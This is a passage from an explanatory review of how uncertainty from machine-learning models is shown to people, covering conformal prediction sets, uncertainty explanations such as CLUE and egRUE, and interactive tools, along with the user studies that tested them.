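Average coverage can also be high when the sets always leave out a rare disease, just as the earlier program that called every lesion benign had a calibration error of zero. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study this problem in plant identification, where endangered species often have few photographs. A developer can set a separate threshold for each species, but with so few photographs the sets become too large to use. Ding and colleagues propose compromises, such as a threshold between the general one and the species' own.

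The guarantee also doesn't apply when new cases differ from the held-out ones, so a hospital with a different camera would have to choose the threshold again.

### Do people choose well from a set?

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets with 450 people, who named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or labelled names in sentences by type. A third worked alone, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which contained the right answer about as often as the top-three lists but were smaller on average. Both kinds of list omitted the model's scores and ranking.

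In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The benefit was largest when a set contained a single answer, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer options to consider. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with slightly larger sets (2.77 answers on average instead of 2.49), accuracy fell to 56.9%.

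The model's first choice was right for 67.2% of the emotions, so people given sets would have done better by always accepting it, if they had known what it was. The same was true for names, but not for photographs. The experiment shows that conformal sets are better than lists of three, but not whether they are better than a single answer with a confidence score, because no group saw the model's first choice by itself.

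Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared ways of displaying uncertainty in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with scores, or a conformal prediction set sorted by the model's confidence. Twelve of the 16 photographs were unlike the training data because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost.

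On ordinary photographs, people did no better with conformal sets than with the top answer or the top ten, and sometimes did worse. On altered photographs, the conformal sets helped somewhat, especially when the sets were small, probably because the shorter lists no longer included the right label. For the 20 hard altered photographs, the top ten contained the right label eight times and the conformal sets contained it 18 times. But those sets were long, averaging 30 labels for half of these photographs and 91 for the other half. The coverage guarantee did not apply to altered photographs, so the sets could have been less reliable with a different kind of alteration.

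Both experiments let people choose an answer outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether this freedom helps. In a study with 2,751 people and 194,407 answers, those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could choose an answer outside it.

If conformal sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, an answer outside the set can be right in at most 5% of cases. Someone who chooses an outside answer in 10% of cases will therefore be wrong at least half of those times. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people went outside the sets about as often as the sets missed the right answer, but that doesn't show they did so in the same cases.

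Forcing people to choose from the set makes α more important to get right, because no user can get a case right if the answer is missing. A lower α makes such cases rarer but gives people larger sets. Straitouri and colleagues earlier used simulated experts to find the best balance. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead try different values on real people and discard those that lead to lower accuracy. To learn faster, they assume that someone who finds the right answer in a large set would also find it in a smaller set that still contains it, so each response provides evidence about several values of α.

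Requiring doctors to choose a diagnosis from the set may be unacceptable, even if it raises average accuracy. A doctor who recognised a rare disease missing from the set would have to enter a diagnosis she knew was wrong.

### A set doesn't show which answer is likelier

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, question whether prediction sets suit most decisions. They compare displays by how well an ideal decision maker could perform using them, and object that a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. Lesions E and F have the same set, "melanoma, mole", although the chance of melanoma is 65% for E and 33% for F. A doctor with only one urgent appointment left should give it to the patient with lesion E, but she can't tell that from the sets. The coverage guarantee doesn't help, since it applies equally to both sets.

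The best reply, which Hullman and colleagues discuss, comes from Kiyani and colleagues (2025). They argue that sets suit risk-averse people who want to limit the damage in nearly every case, even if their average result is worse. Such a person finds the worst outcome each action could have if the true answer is in the set, then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. To do this, she needs to know only which answers are in the set. A doctor following this rule would order a biopsy whenever melanoma was in the set, as it is for both E and F.

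This answers the objection for biopsies if there are enough appointments for everyone, but not for the last urgent appointment. The rule also shares the weakness of average coverage, because it protects a cautious doctor only when the set contains the dangerous diagnosis. Adding the model's probabilities to each set would supply the missing ranking if they are calibrated, but the set would then be little more than a list of the most likely answers with a well-chosen cutoff.

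### Choosing a format

The choice of display should start from the decision the user has to make. A percentage is enough for an owner with one fixed target, while dots or a curve are better if the target may change. An ordered category can be enough for choosing between two actions, such as accepting a prediction or checking it, if the boundary between categories falls where the better action changes. In the earlier umbrella example, that point was a one-in-three chance of rain, so a display that turned from green to yellow at 50% would leave people wet too often. Sets are most useful when there are many possible answers and the user can recognise the right one on a short list, as an amateur botanist might by comparing photographs.

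Readers without statistical training often do well with less detail. McGrath and colleagues describe a farming game by Greis and colleagues in which players used weather forecasts. Players earned more when the forecasts showed uncertainty, but a simpler picture worked better than the full distribution. In a game by Roulston and colleagues about salting roads before snow, error bars increased profits, and adding exact probabilities did not raise them further. But simplifying removes detail that trained readers may use, since the machine-learning experts in the rent study seemed to respond to how wide a curve was.

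The best format also depends on how large the uncertainty is. When it is small, a conformal set often has one member and looks like an ordinary prediction, so the choice of format makes little difference. When it is large, a list of 91 labels may be accurate but is too long to check, and a plain statement that the model can't narrow down the answer would save the user time. Displaying large uncertainty more prominently can also make people less willing to follow a prediction, as Leffrang and Müller found with forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good people's own forecasts would have been.

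## Can explaining why a model is uncertain help people predict its doubts?

A percentage or a set of answers shows how uncertain a model is, but users have to guess what causes the uncertainty. An uncertainty explanation identifies the features responsible. In one small experiment, such explanations made people much better at predicting how uncertain a model would be about a new case, mainly because people stopped expecting uncertainty where there was none. There is much less evidence that these explanations improve decisions.

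### How CLUE changes an input until the model is sure

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method from Antorán and colleagues, searches for a small change to an input that would make the model certain. Directly adjusting the pixels in whichever direction lowers the uncertainty fastest tends to produce what looks like random noise. CLUE avoids this by using a second network, a generative model trained to produce realistic inputs. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder generates an input from such a code.

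If the classifier were uncertain about a lesion, the encoder would turn the photograph into a code. The decoder would redraw the photograph from that code, and the software would measure how uncertain the classifier is about the redrawn version. The software would then adjust the code slightly to reduce the uncertainty without moving far from the original, and repeat this up to 35 times. The decoder would draw the final code as a photograph, and the display would highlight where it differs from the original, with different colours for what was added and removed. If the input is a table, the display highlights every category that changed and every number that moved by at least 15 percentile points.

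At each step, the software tries to make this total smaller:

L(z) = H(x) + λ × Σᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|

Here z is the code, x is the input the decoder generates from it, and x₀ is the original input. H is the model's uncertainty about x, such as the entropy of its probabilities. The sum measures how far x is from x₀, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The distance term discourages the software from replacing the lesion with any textbook mole, but if it were the only term, the best choice would be to change nothing.

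Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 50% chance of being a melanoma and a 50% chance of being a mole. The distances in this example are made up, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

| Version of the photograph | Chance of melanoma | Uncertainty | λ × distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Slightly smoother outline | 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Slightly more ragged outline | 90% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
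| A completely different mole | 1% | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The classifier is most certain about the different mole, but that mole is too far from the original to be a useful explanation. The two changes to the outline score equally well, and either would show the user that the outline makes the classifier uncertain. The full formula has an optional term that penalises a change of prediction, but Antorán and colleagues switched it off in their main experiments. The altered photograph therefore shows what would make the classifier certain, but its diagnosis may still be wrong.

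Unlike an ordinary heatmap, CLUE can highlight something absent, such as a missing stroke that would turn an ambiguous digit into a clear 7. But its explanations depend on how accurately its generative model reproduces images. Antorán and colleagues found that a weak generative model fails to reproduce unusual features, so CLUE highlights those errors as well as the causes of uncertainty. This is a particular risk in medicine, where the unusual feature may be the one that matters.

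### Predicting when the model will be sure

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on two models. One used four features to predict law students' academic performance, and the other used seven features to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Each question showed participants one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about. Participants then predicted whether the model would be certain about a new case.

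In one question, the uncertain case was a white man under 25 with one earlier conviction. The certain case was a Black man, also under 25, with no earlier convictions, and the new case was a Hispanic man with none. To answer, participants had to judge whether the uncertainty in the first case came from the man's record or his race.

Forty graduate students in machine learning, in four groups of ten, each answered 18 questions. The groups differed in the source of the certain case, which was CLUE, a person who looked for a similar case, a random draw, or a gradient method that changed the uncertain case by one step in the direction that lowered uncertainty fastest.

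| Source of the certain case | All questions | Model certain about the new case | Model uncertain about the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Gradient method | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

These percentages imply that the model was certain about ten of the 18 new cases. Someone who answered "certain" every time would have scored 55.6%, better than the group that saw the gradient method's cases.

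CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from the cases where the model was certain. All four groups recognised nearly all the uncertain cases, probably because a pilot participant had matched each new case with a similar uncertain one, so participants could do well on these by assuming that similar cases have similar uncertainty. But participants given random pairs wrongly expected the model to be uncertain in 69% of the cases where it was certain, compared with 29% for those given CLUE. In a clinic, this kind of mistake would lead a doctor to double-check good predictions, but not to miss uncertain ones.

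CLUE may have helped because it changes little besides the features that affect the uncertainty. Two real people usually also differ in irrelevant ways, which makes it harder to see which features matter.

The experiment was small, and its statistical tests treated all the answers as independent even though each person gave 18. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that their p-values are low enough to be convincing. The size of the difference supports their argument, since people in the CLUE group answered 3.6 more questions correctly on average than people who saw human-chosen cases. It is less clear whether the result would hold for people who know nothing about machine learning, or for other data, since most of the difference comes from ten cases.

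*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) recommends two safeguards for forward simulation. Participants should make predictions about cases whose explanations they have not seen, and a control group should see the same examples without explanations. The main CLUE experiment had only the first safeguard, because the random group saw different certain cases. A smaller experiment by Antorán and colleagues had both. They removed sevens with a crossed stem and fours with a closed top from a set of handwritten digits, so a network trained on the rest had high epistemic uncertainty about such digits. Five graduate students who saw examples labelled as certain or uncertain predicted the network's uncertainty correctly 67% of the time. Five others, who also saw CLUE's changes to the uncertain examples, were right 88% of the time. Ten people is a very small sample, but the researchers knew what had caused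 the uncertainty, and CLUE's pictures seem to have helped people find it.

People did not make decisions with the model's help in either experiment, and those who are good at forward simulation are not necessarily good at judging advice. In practice, they would not need to predict the model's uncertainty, since the software can display it. Understanding its causes could still help a developer decide which training data to collect, or a doctor decide which part of a lesion to examine again, but no CLUE experiment has included either use.

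### Several ways to resolve the same doubt

CLUE normally returns one altered input, although several may be equally good, like the smoother and more ragged outlines in the example. A doctor who saw only the smoother outline might take it as a sign that the lesion is a mole.

*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) introduces versions of CLUE that return several alternatives. One version, δ-CLUE, starts the search from many points and keeps every result within a set distance of the original code. Many of these results are nearly identical, so another version, ∇-CLUE, adds a reward for differences between them. For one ambiguous digit, it produced both a clear 7 and a clear 9. Showing both makes it obvious that the model is uncertain between 7 and 9, which people couldn't see from a single altered digit.

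They also developed a faster method, GLAM-CLUE, which learns one change to the code for a whole group of inputs, such as all uncertain fours. It takes about 0.02 seconds per digit, compared with 4.7 seconds for CLUE. It also preserves the digit's identity more reliably, since the classifier still labeled 98% of the altered fours as fours, compared with 87% after CLUE's changes. Because the change is the same for the whole group, it can show a developer what generally makes fours hard to classify, but it may miss what is unusual about a particular four.

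Ley and colleagues did not test any of these methods on people. They hope the benefits found for CLUE will carry over, but say further human experiments would be desirable. Showing several alternatives could convey the model's uncertainty more accurately, but it gives the user more pictures to compare.

### Dividing the uncertainty among features

CLUE shows users an altered version of a patient's data. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) instead leave the data unchanged and calculate how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty. Their method, egRUE, adds a decoder to the prediction model. The model compresses each patient's data into a few numbers before making its prediction, and the decoder reconstructs the data from those numbers. Because the decoder learns from the same patients as the model, it should reconstruct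 data from similar patients well and data from unusual patients badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the prediction is unreliable.

An error matters more if the prediction depends heavily on the feature in question, so egRUE weights the errors by importance:

uncertainty = Σⱼ wⱼ × |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value, and wⱼ is the feature's share of the total importance for the prediction. Suppose the decoder gets a patient's diet score wrong by 0.8 and her age wrong by 0.3, on comparable scales. If diet has a weight of 0.1 and age a weight of 0.6, diet adds 0.08 to the uncertainty and age adds 0.18, even though the decoder reconstructed age more accurately.

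Wang, Duell and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whom a screening model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. He drank and smoked but was otherwise healthy. The prediction's uncertainty score was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. The model's data showed whether he smoked but not how much, and an oncologist who saw the explanation responded, "We must know how much he smokes."

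That response is more useful than distrusting the prediction because it suggests what to ask the patient. But the oncologist had to supply the reasoning. The explanation shows that the decoder reconstructed the smoking value poorly and that the prediction depended on it, but not that the model lacked details about his smoking. The number 0.48 could also mean that the value was hard to reconstruct because few smokers in the training data were so healthy in other ways. In that case, collecting data on more such patients would address the problem, but asking this man how much he smokes would not.

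For images, egRUE colours the pixels by their contribution. In one example, a classifier mistook an immature blood cell for a mature one. An ordinary heatmap highlighted most of the cell, while egRUE highlighted the nucleus, whose shape was unusual for a mature cell. A specialist would then know to look at the nucleus again, but one well-chosen example doesn't show how often the method works this well.

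### Five medical experts and nine blood cells

Wang, Duell and colleagues tested egRUE's explanations on five medical experts, each of whom saw nine blood cells. The classifier was right about three cells, all with low uncertainty. It was wrong about the other six, three with high uncertainty and three with low. For each cell, the experts saw the prediction and an uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed. They then saw the explanation and reported whether it raised, lowered or did not change their confidence in the prediction.

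Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. But half of the 30 responses were about errors with low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts reason to agree. The total of 12 doesn't show how often experts ignored a high score rather than being misled by a low one. A better explanation might help experts who ignore high scores, but misleadingly low scores call for a better uncertainty estimate.

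The explanations tended to raise confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For the wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the results were mixed, and in four of the 15 responses the expert became more confident in a wrong answer. In all four, the expert's reason was that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. This points to a risk, although Wang, Duell and colleagues treat it as a mitigating detail. A doctor who sees that the software is uncertain about the same part of the cell as she is may conclude that it reasons well and trust its answer more, even when the answer is wrong.

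The study had no control group, so some of the changes in confidence might have occurred if the experts had looked at the cells again without an explanation. A change in confidence matters to a patient only if it changes the diagnosis, and the study can't show whether it did because the experts weren't asked to decide again after seeing the explanation.

### Showing or suppressing uncertainty within an explanation

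CLUE and egRUE explain a prediction's uncertainty, but an ordinary explanation can be uncertain too. If a bar chart shows how much a patient's blood pressure raised her estimated risk, and the reading was unreliable, the length of the bar is also unreliable. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compared two ways of dealing with this: showing the uncertainty by adding a range to each bar, or suppressing it by shortening the bars for unreliable measurements and lengthening others to compensate.

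The example system scores wine from five chemical measurements. Bars show how much each measurement moves the score above or below the average. The readings for alcohol and vinegar taint are uncertain.

| Measurement | Ordinary bar | Suppressed bar |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (uncertain) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint (uncertain) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Acidity (pH) | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
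| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |

The bars come from LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple weighted sum. To suppress the uncertain measurements, the researchers add a penalty when fitting the weights:

penalty = λ × Σⱼ (σⱼ × wⱼ)²

Here wⱼ is the weight of measurement j and σⱼ is the uncertainty of its reading, so a large weight is penalized more if the reading is unreliable.

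This changes the explanation but not the model. The display makes alcohol look less important, but the wine system still depends on it as much as before, so a wrong alcohol reading would affect the score just as much. Wang, Zhang and Lim acknowledge this mismatch. They also describe a way to retrain the model to depend less on unreliable measurements, but they did not use it with participants because it would have changed the predictions as well as the explanations. Users could see the change by comparing the suppressed bars with the original ones.

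The researchers interviewed 12 people from a university and found that some misused the ranges. One participant believed that a low level of vinegar taint should improve a wine, but the system gave it a contribution of −0.1. Because the display showed an uncertainty of 1.0, she kept her own opinion and added a full point to her estimate of the wine's score. Another participant saw the ranges on the separate bars and concluded that the overall score was less certain than before, although the ranges only divided up uncertainty that the system had already shown. Suppression could also make people less careful. One person who saw suppressed bars with ranges said, "I just assume the system already accounts for it."

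In the main experiment, 131 online workers judged whether wines deserved a score above 50. Each person used two of five versions of the system and judged 15 wines with each. The researchers had planned to show the uncertainty as small probability curves, but many people in a pilot study struggled to read them, so they used plus-or-minus numbers instead.

| Explanation | Right decisions out of 15 | Trust (−3 to 3) |
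|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bars | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| Bars with ranges | 12.0 | no significant difference |
| Suppressed bars | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Suppressed bars with ranges | 13.6 | 1.87 |

Adding ranges to ordinary bars slowed people by three seconds per wine and did not improve their decisions. Suppressing the uncertain measurements raised trust and led to about one more right decision in 15.

However, the system was right about every wine. Participants heard that it could be wrong, but anyone who followed it would have scored 15 out of 15, so every wrong decision was a case of under-reliance. A display that made people accept all advice without thinking would have produced the same improvement. Wang, Zhang and Lim chose this design deliberately and did not set out to measure whether trust was appropriate. They expect suppressed explanations to cause misplaced trust when the system is wrong.

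The ranges also affected people differently. Among participants who saw them, those comfortable with uncertainty gave scores within about 2.1 points of the system's, while those less comfortable were about 3.6 points away. Again, the experiment can't show which group responded better, because the system had no errors to catch. A wine inspector needs to know when an alcohol reading is unreliable enough to change the decision, even if this makes her less comfortable with the system. The safer course is to retrain the model to depend less on bad readings, or to measure the alcohol again.

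### Can users rely on these explanations?

Before a doctor acts on an explanation of uncertainty, she needs to know it highlights the right features. Schiller and colleagues proposed eight measures for checking this without users and tried them on wine quality data and handwritten digits. As described earlier, their colours show how much a feature's importance varies between predictions.

One test was whether the software gives the same explanation when it runs again on the same input. On the wine data, gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the features almost identically each time, with average correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlation was about 0.12 for LIME and close to zero for SHAP, a sampling method based on Shapley values. Running either of these twice could put a different feature at the top of the list for the same wine and trained model. Schiller and colleagues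 expected this result because both methods use random samples, so their importance scores vary even when the predictions don't. The colours therefore reflect both this variation and the model's uncertainty.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations pick out an obviously abnormal feature. They moved one wine measurement far outside its usual range and checked whether it rose in the ranking of uncertain features. It rose with the gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation but fell with LIME and SHAP. When they inverted the colours of small patches in the digit images, those patches fell in the ranking with every method. They could not tell whether the explanations had failed or the test was unsuitable for images, so users should not yet assume that a part of a picture is normal because the explanation leaves it uncoloured.

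Schiller and colleagues also found that different explanation methods did well on different inputs. For each measure, they ranked the inputs by how well each method explained them, then compared the methods' rankings. In 12 of the 16 comparisons (eight measures on two datasets), the average correlation was below 0.5. One method may therefore explain a case well when another explains it badly. Two hospitals could use the same classifier with different explanation software and get their best explanations for different patients. The researchers did not directly compare which pixels the methods highlighted, so the result doesn't show whether those differed. They note that some disagreement is normal because the methods work in different ways.

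The measures also have problems. One replaces the most highlighted features with neutral values and checks whether the model becomes more certain, as it should if those features caused the uncertainty. But the replacement can create an input unlike anything in the training data, which adds new uncertainty. On the wine data, different methods tended to score well on the same inputs, with a correlation of 0.82, but on the digits the correlation was only 0.04. A more targeted test changes the suspected cause to something found in the training data, as Koole and colleagues did with the white backgrounds of lesion photographs.

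The evaluation involved no users, so it is unknown whether explanations that score well on these measures would help people more. A low score for repeatability is still a good reason not to show an explanation. A doctor who orders a test because the software highlighted smoking should not find that it highlights age when she reopens the same record.

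## Do interactive tools help people judge a model's uncertainty?

Interactive tools let people test a model instead of only looking at its output. People often find such tools useful, but experiments have not shown that interaction makes them better at deciding when to follow a model. Few of those experiments directly measured how well people judge uncertainty.

### What interaction adds

CLUE searches for a change to an input that would make a model certain. With a what-if tool, the user changes the input herself and sees how the prediction and its uncertainty change.

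Filtering the data shows how a model behaves on cases like the one at hand. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes a tool that does this for data in tables. It first plots the model's average predictions as a curve, such as bike rentals at each hour of the day. The user can narrow the data to weekends, then to winter weekends, and watch the curve change. The tool can also plot the true outcomes beside the predictions. With data on the Titanic's passengers, this comparison showed that a model underestimated the survival chances of 30-year-old women. An overall calibration score could hide such an error because it averages over all passengers.

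Filters also determine which cases a user sees. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, had people check a simulated classifier's labels for 25 images and then measured their trust in it. People who saw only images labelled with high confidence later changed fewer of the classifier's labels and trusted it more. The images seemed to matter more than which of seven displays accompanied them. A user who filters out difficult cases could therefore trust a model too much.

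*Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (Becker, Gagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the chances of rain, snow, freezing rain and ice pellets. If forecasters look only at the most likely type, they miss more freezing rain than with older methods. If they issued a warning whenever the chance of freezing rain was at least 21%, they would catch as much of it as with one of those methods, but with more false alarms. A slider for this threshold would let forecasters see the trade-off.

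Some tools also answer follow-up questions, such as which feature mattered most or what would reverse the prediction.

### A session with the winter-weather model

Becker and colleagues built a web tool in which a forecaster clicks on a map to see the temperature at different heights above that point. She can drag this temperature profile into a new shape, and the four probabilities and the epistemic uncertainty update immediately.

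Freezing rain and ice pellets can both start as snow that melts in a warm layer of air and then falls through a freezing layer near the ground. Drops that refreeze on the way down land as ice pellets, while the others freeze when they hit the road. The model gives each type of precipitation k an amount of evidence, eₖ. A type's probability is its share of the total evidence, and the epistemic uncertainty depends on how much evidence there is altogether:

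u = 4 / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

With no evidence at all, u is 1, and it approaches zero as the evidence grows. A session might go like this, with made-up numbers and no chance of snow:

| Change to the profile | Freezing rain | Ice pellets | Rain | Total evidence | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% | 76 | 0.05 |
| Air near the ground 2 °C colder | 48% | 50% | 2% | 46 | 0.08 |
| Air near the ground 4 °C colder | 15% | 85% | 0% | 76 | 0.05 |
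| Air near the ground 1 °C warmer | 45% | 5% | 50% | 46 | 0.08 |
| A second warm layer added | 40% | 35% | 25% | 6 | 0.40 |

The forecaster has found two points where the model's prediction becomes uncertain, one on the colder side of the original profile and one on the warmer side. Estimates of the temperature near the ground can be wrong by 4 °C, so the true profile could lie beyond either point. She has no reason to lower the 80%, because the model was trained on profiles with similar errors and a calibrated probability already allows for them. But she now knows that the prediction depends on the temperature near the ground, and she can look for a thermometer reading from the area.

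The last row shows a different kind of doubt. Its probabilities could belong to an ordinary borderline case, but the high value of u suggests that the training data contained few profiles like this one. A low value would be less informative because, as described earlier, common kinds of neural network can become more confident on unusual inputs.

What-if tools also make it easy to create inputs that can't exist. Kleinau and colleagues give the example of changing the month in the bike data without changing the season, which could produce a July day in winter. A model's uncertainty about such a day has little practical use. FINCH avoids the problem by using only real records, but it is less useful when few records resemble the user's case.

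### Static, animated and interactive displays compared

Stein and Williamson (2022), in *Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations*, tested whether animation or interaction helps people understand a Bayesian model, which represents unknown quantities as probability distributions. Their model estimated waiting times at several cafés. Participants saw it in four forms:

| | Not interactive | Interactive |
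|---|---|---|
| Static | Box plots of each café's waiting times | Clicking on a waiting time at one café updates the box plots for the others |
| Animated | A sequence of random possible outcomes | Clicking on a café plays the outcomes in order of its waiting time |

In one task, participants learned that a friend had waited exactly six minutes at an unnamed sandwich shop and that the current wait at a shop called Sandys was between 3.5 and 4 minutes. They then said how confident they were that the friend had gone to another shop, Mesys. Ordinary box plots can't show how waiting times at different shops are related, but in the interactive version participants could click on Sandys and see the other plots change.

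The 22 participants, recruited from a university's staff and its current and former students, each did 24 tasks with two of the four displays, which produced 1,056 responses. They earned up to ten points per response and saw their result immediately. The person with the most points won a £50 voucher. For decisions, the points depended on how good the choice was on average according to the model, and participants could spread ten chips over several options. For comprehension, they depended on how far the participant's probabilities were from the model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

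D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the model's probability for an outcome and q is the participant's. D penalises unwarranted certainty heavily. If the model gives an event an 80% chance, D is 0.09 (with natural logarithms) for a participant who says 60% and 0.43 for one who says 99%, although both answers are about equally far from 80%.

Stein and Williamson compared each person's points on the same task with different displays. The table gives the range that contains the middle half of these differences.

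| Comparison | Decisions | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Animated minus static | −0.38 to 0.84 | −1.36 to 0.85 |
| Interactive minus non-interactive | −0.92 to 1.33 | −0.69 to 0.85 |

They conclude that neither animation nor interaction had an effect, because every range includes zero. They also found no effect on response times. But each range covers the middle half of the individual differences, so it shows how much people's results varied, not how precisely the study measured the average effect. If the differences follow a bell curve, such a range includes zero unless the average effect is larger than about two thirds of a standard deviation, so this test could easily miss a moderate benefit.

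Half the tasks also lacked extra information, such as the wait at Sandys, so clicking could reveal less. Combining them with the other tasks could have hidden a benefit in those where interaction was most useful. The study does not support the idea that interaction helps, but it is only weak evidence against it.

### Interactive explanations and unfamiliar cases

A much larger experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, included cases unlike the AI's training data, where its epistemic uncertainty should be high. Online workers predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, whether they would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. The unfamiliar cases were defendants younger, or biographies shorter, than any in the training data.

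| Accuracy alone | AI, familiar | People, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Professions | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some groups saw the AI's prediction with the important features coloured. Others could also change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, to see whether the prediction changed. For biographies, they could also adjust how many words were highlighted.

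For both familiar and unfamiliar cases, people with interactive explanations were no more accurate than people with static ones, and they accepted wrong predictions about as often. They also took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for the other participants. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people rated the AI's help as more useful when the explanations were interactive.

In those two tasks, people agreed with the AI roughly ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised that the AI's predictions were less reliable for these defendants. However, in the task about release terms, the answers of participants who had no AI assistance also matched the AI's less often, so the drop in agreement is not good evidence that anyone noticed the AI's uncertainty.

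Interaction may have drawn attention to the wrong features. In the release task, people who had used the interactive tool more often named age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less often named earlier convictions, which predicted the outcome better. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that such tools could reinforce people's biases. Some users also need more guidance. One pilot participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

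Participants never had to estimate how sure the AI was, so they may have learned something from the sliders that their decisions did not show. But people don't necessarily use the uncertainty information that an interactive tool displays. In *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), 500 people had up to ten minutes to search a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic. Most had an AI that suggested posts, and some of these also saw its confidence, an influential keyword or both. This extra information didn't significantly affect how often people used the suggestions or how much they trusted the AI. They accepted more suggestions when only 9% of the posts were relevant than when 36% were, even though the AI was less accurate in that harder search.

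### Technical training is no guarantee

Many explanation tools are meant for data scientists, who build models themselves. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted incomes. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how much every feature contributes to a prediction.

The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as badly written software might do with missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the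 charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using static images from the same tools. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they found the explanations just as reasonable as the others did and were just as willing to deploy the model. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant.

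More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model. But the effect of experience was small. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with how reasonable people found the explanations and −0.27 with how reasonable they found the model, so it accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation in those ratings.

### Asking follow-up questions

One of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed wanted a tool that could follow up on a user's conclusions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a conversational assistant with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Some explored explanations on a dashboard and others through a conversation, one version of which used a large language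 model.

Users of the assistant could ask how a feature affects creditworthiness in general, which features mattered most for this applicant, and which steps led to the prediction. They could also ask for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, or for the prediction on an altered profile. None of these questions is about how sure the AI is. The question about the smallest change comes closest, because if a tiny change would reverse a prediction, that prediction is near the model's boundary between yes and no.

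The conversation improved people's understanding and trust slightly compared with the dashboard, but both groups clearly over-relied on the AI. The version that used a language model increased this over-reliance. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand the system better than they do. Fluent answers may strengthen the illusion by making the explanations sound more plausible.

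### What a usability score leaves out

Developers often evaluate a tool with the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive, for example that the system is easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are negative, for example that it is needlessly complex. The score runs from 0 to 100:

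score = 2.5 × [Σ (rating − 1) over odd statements + Σ (5 − rating) over even statements]

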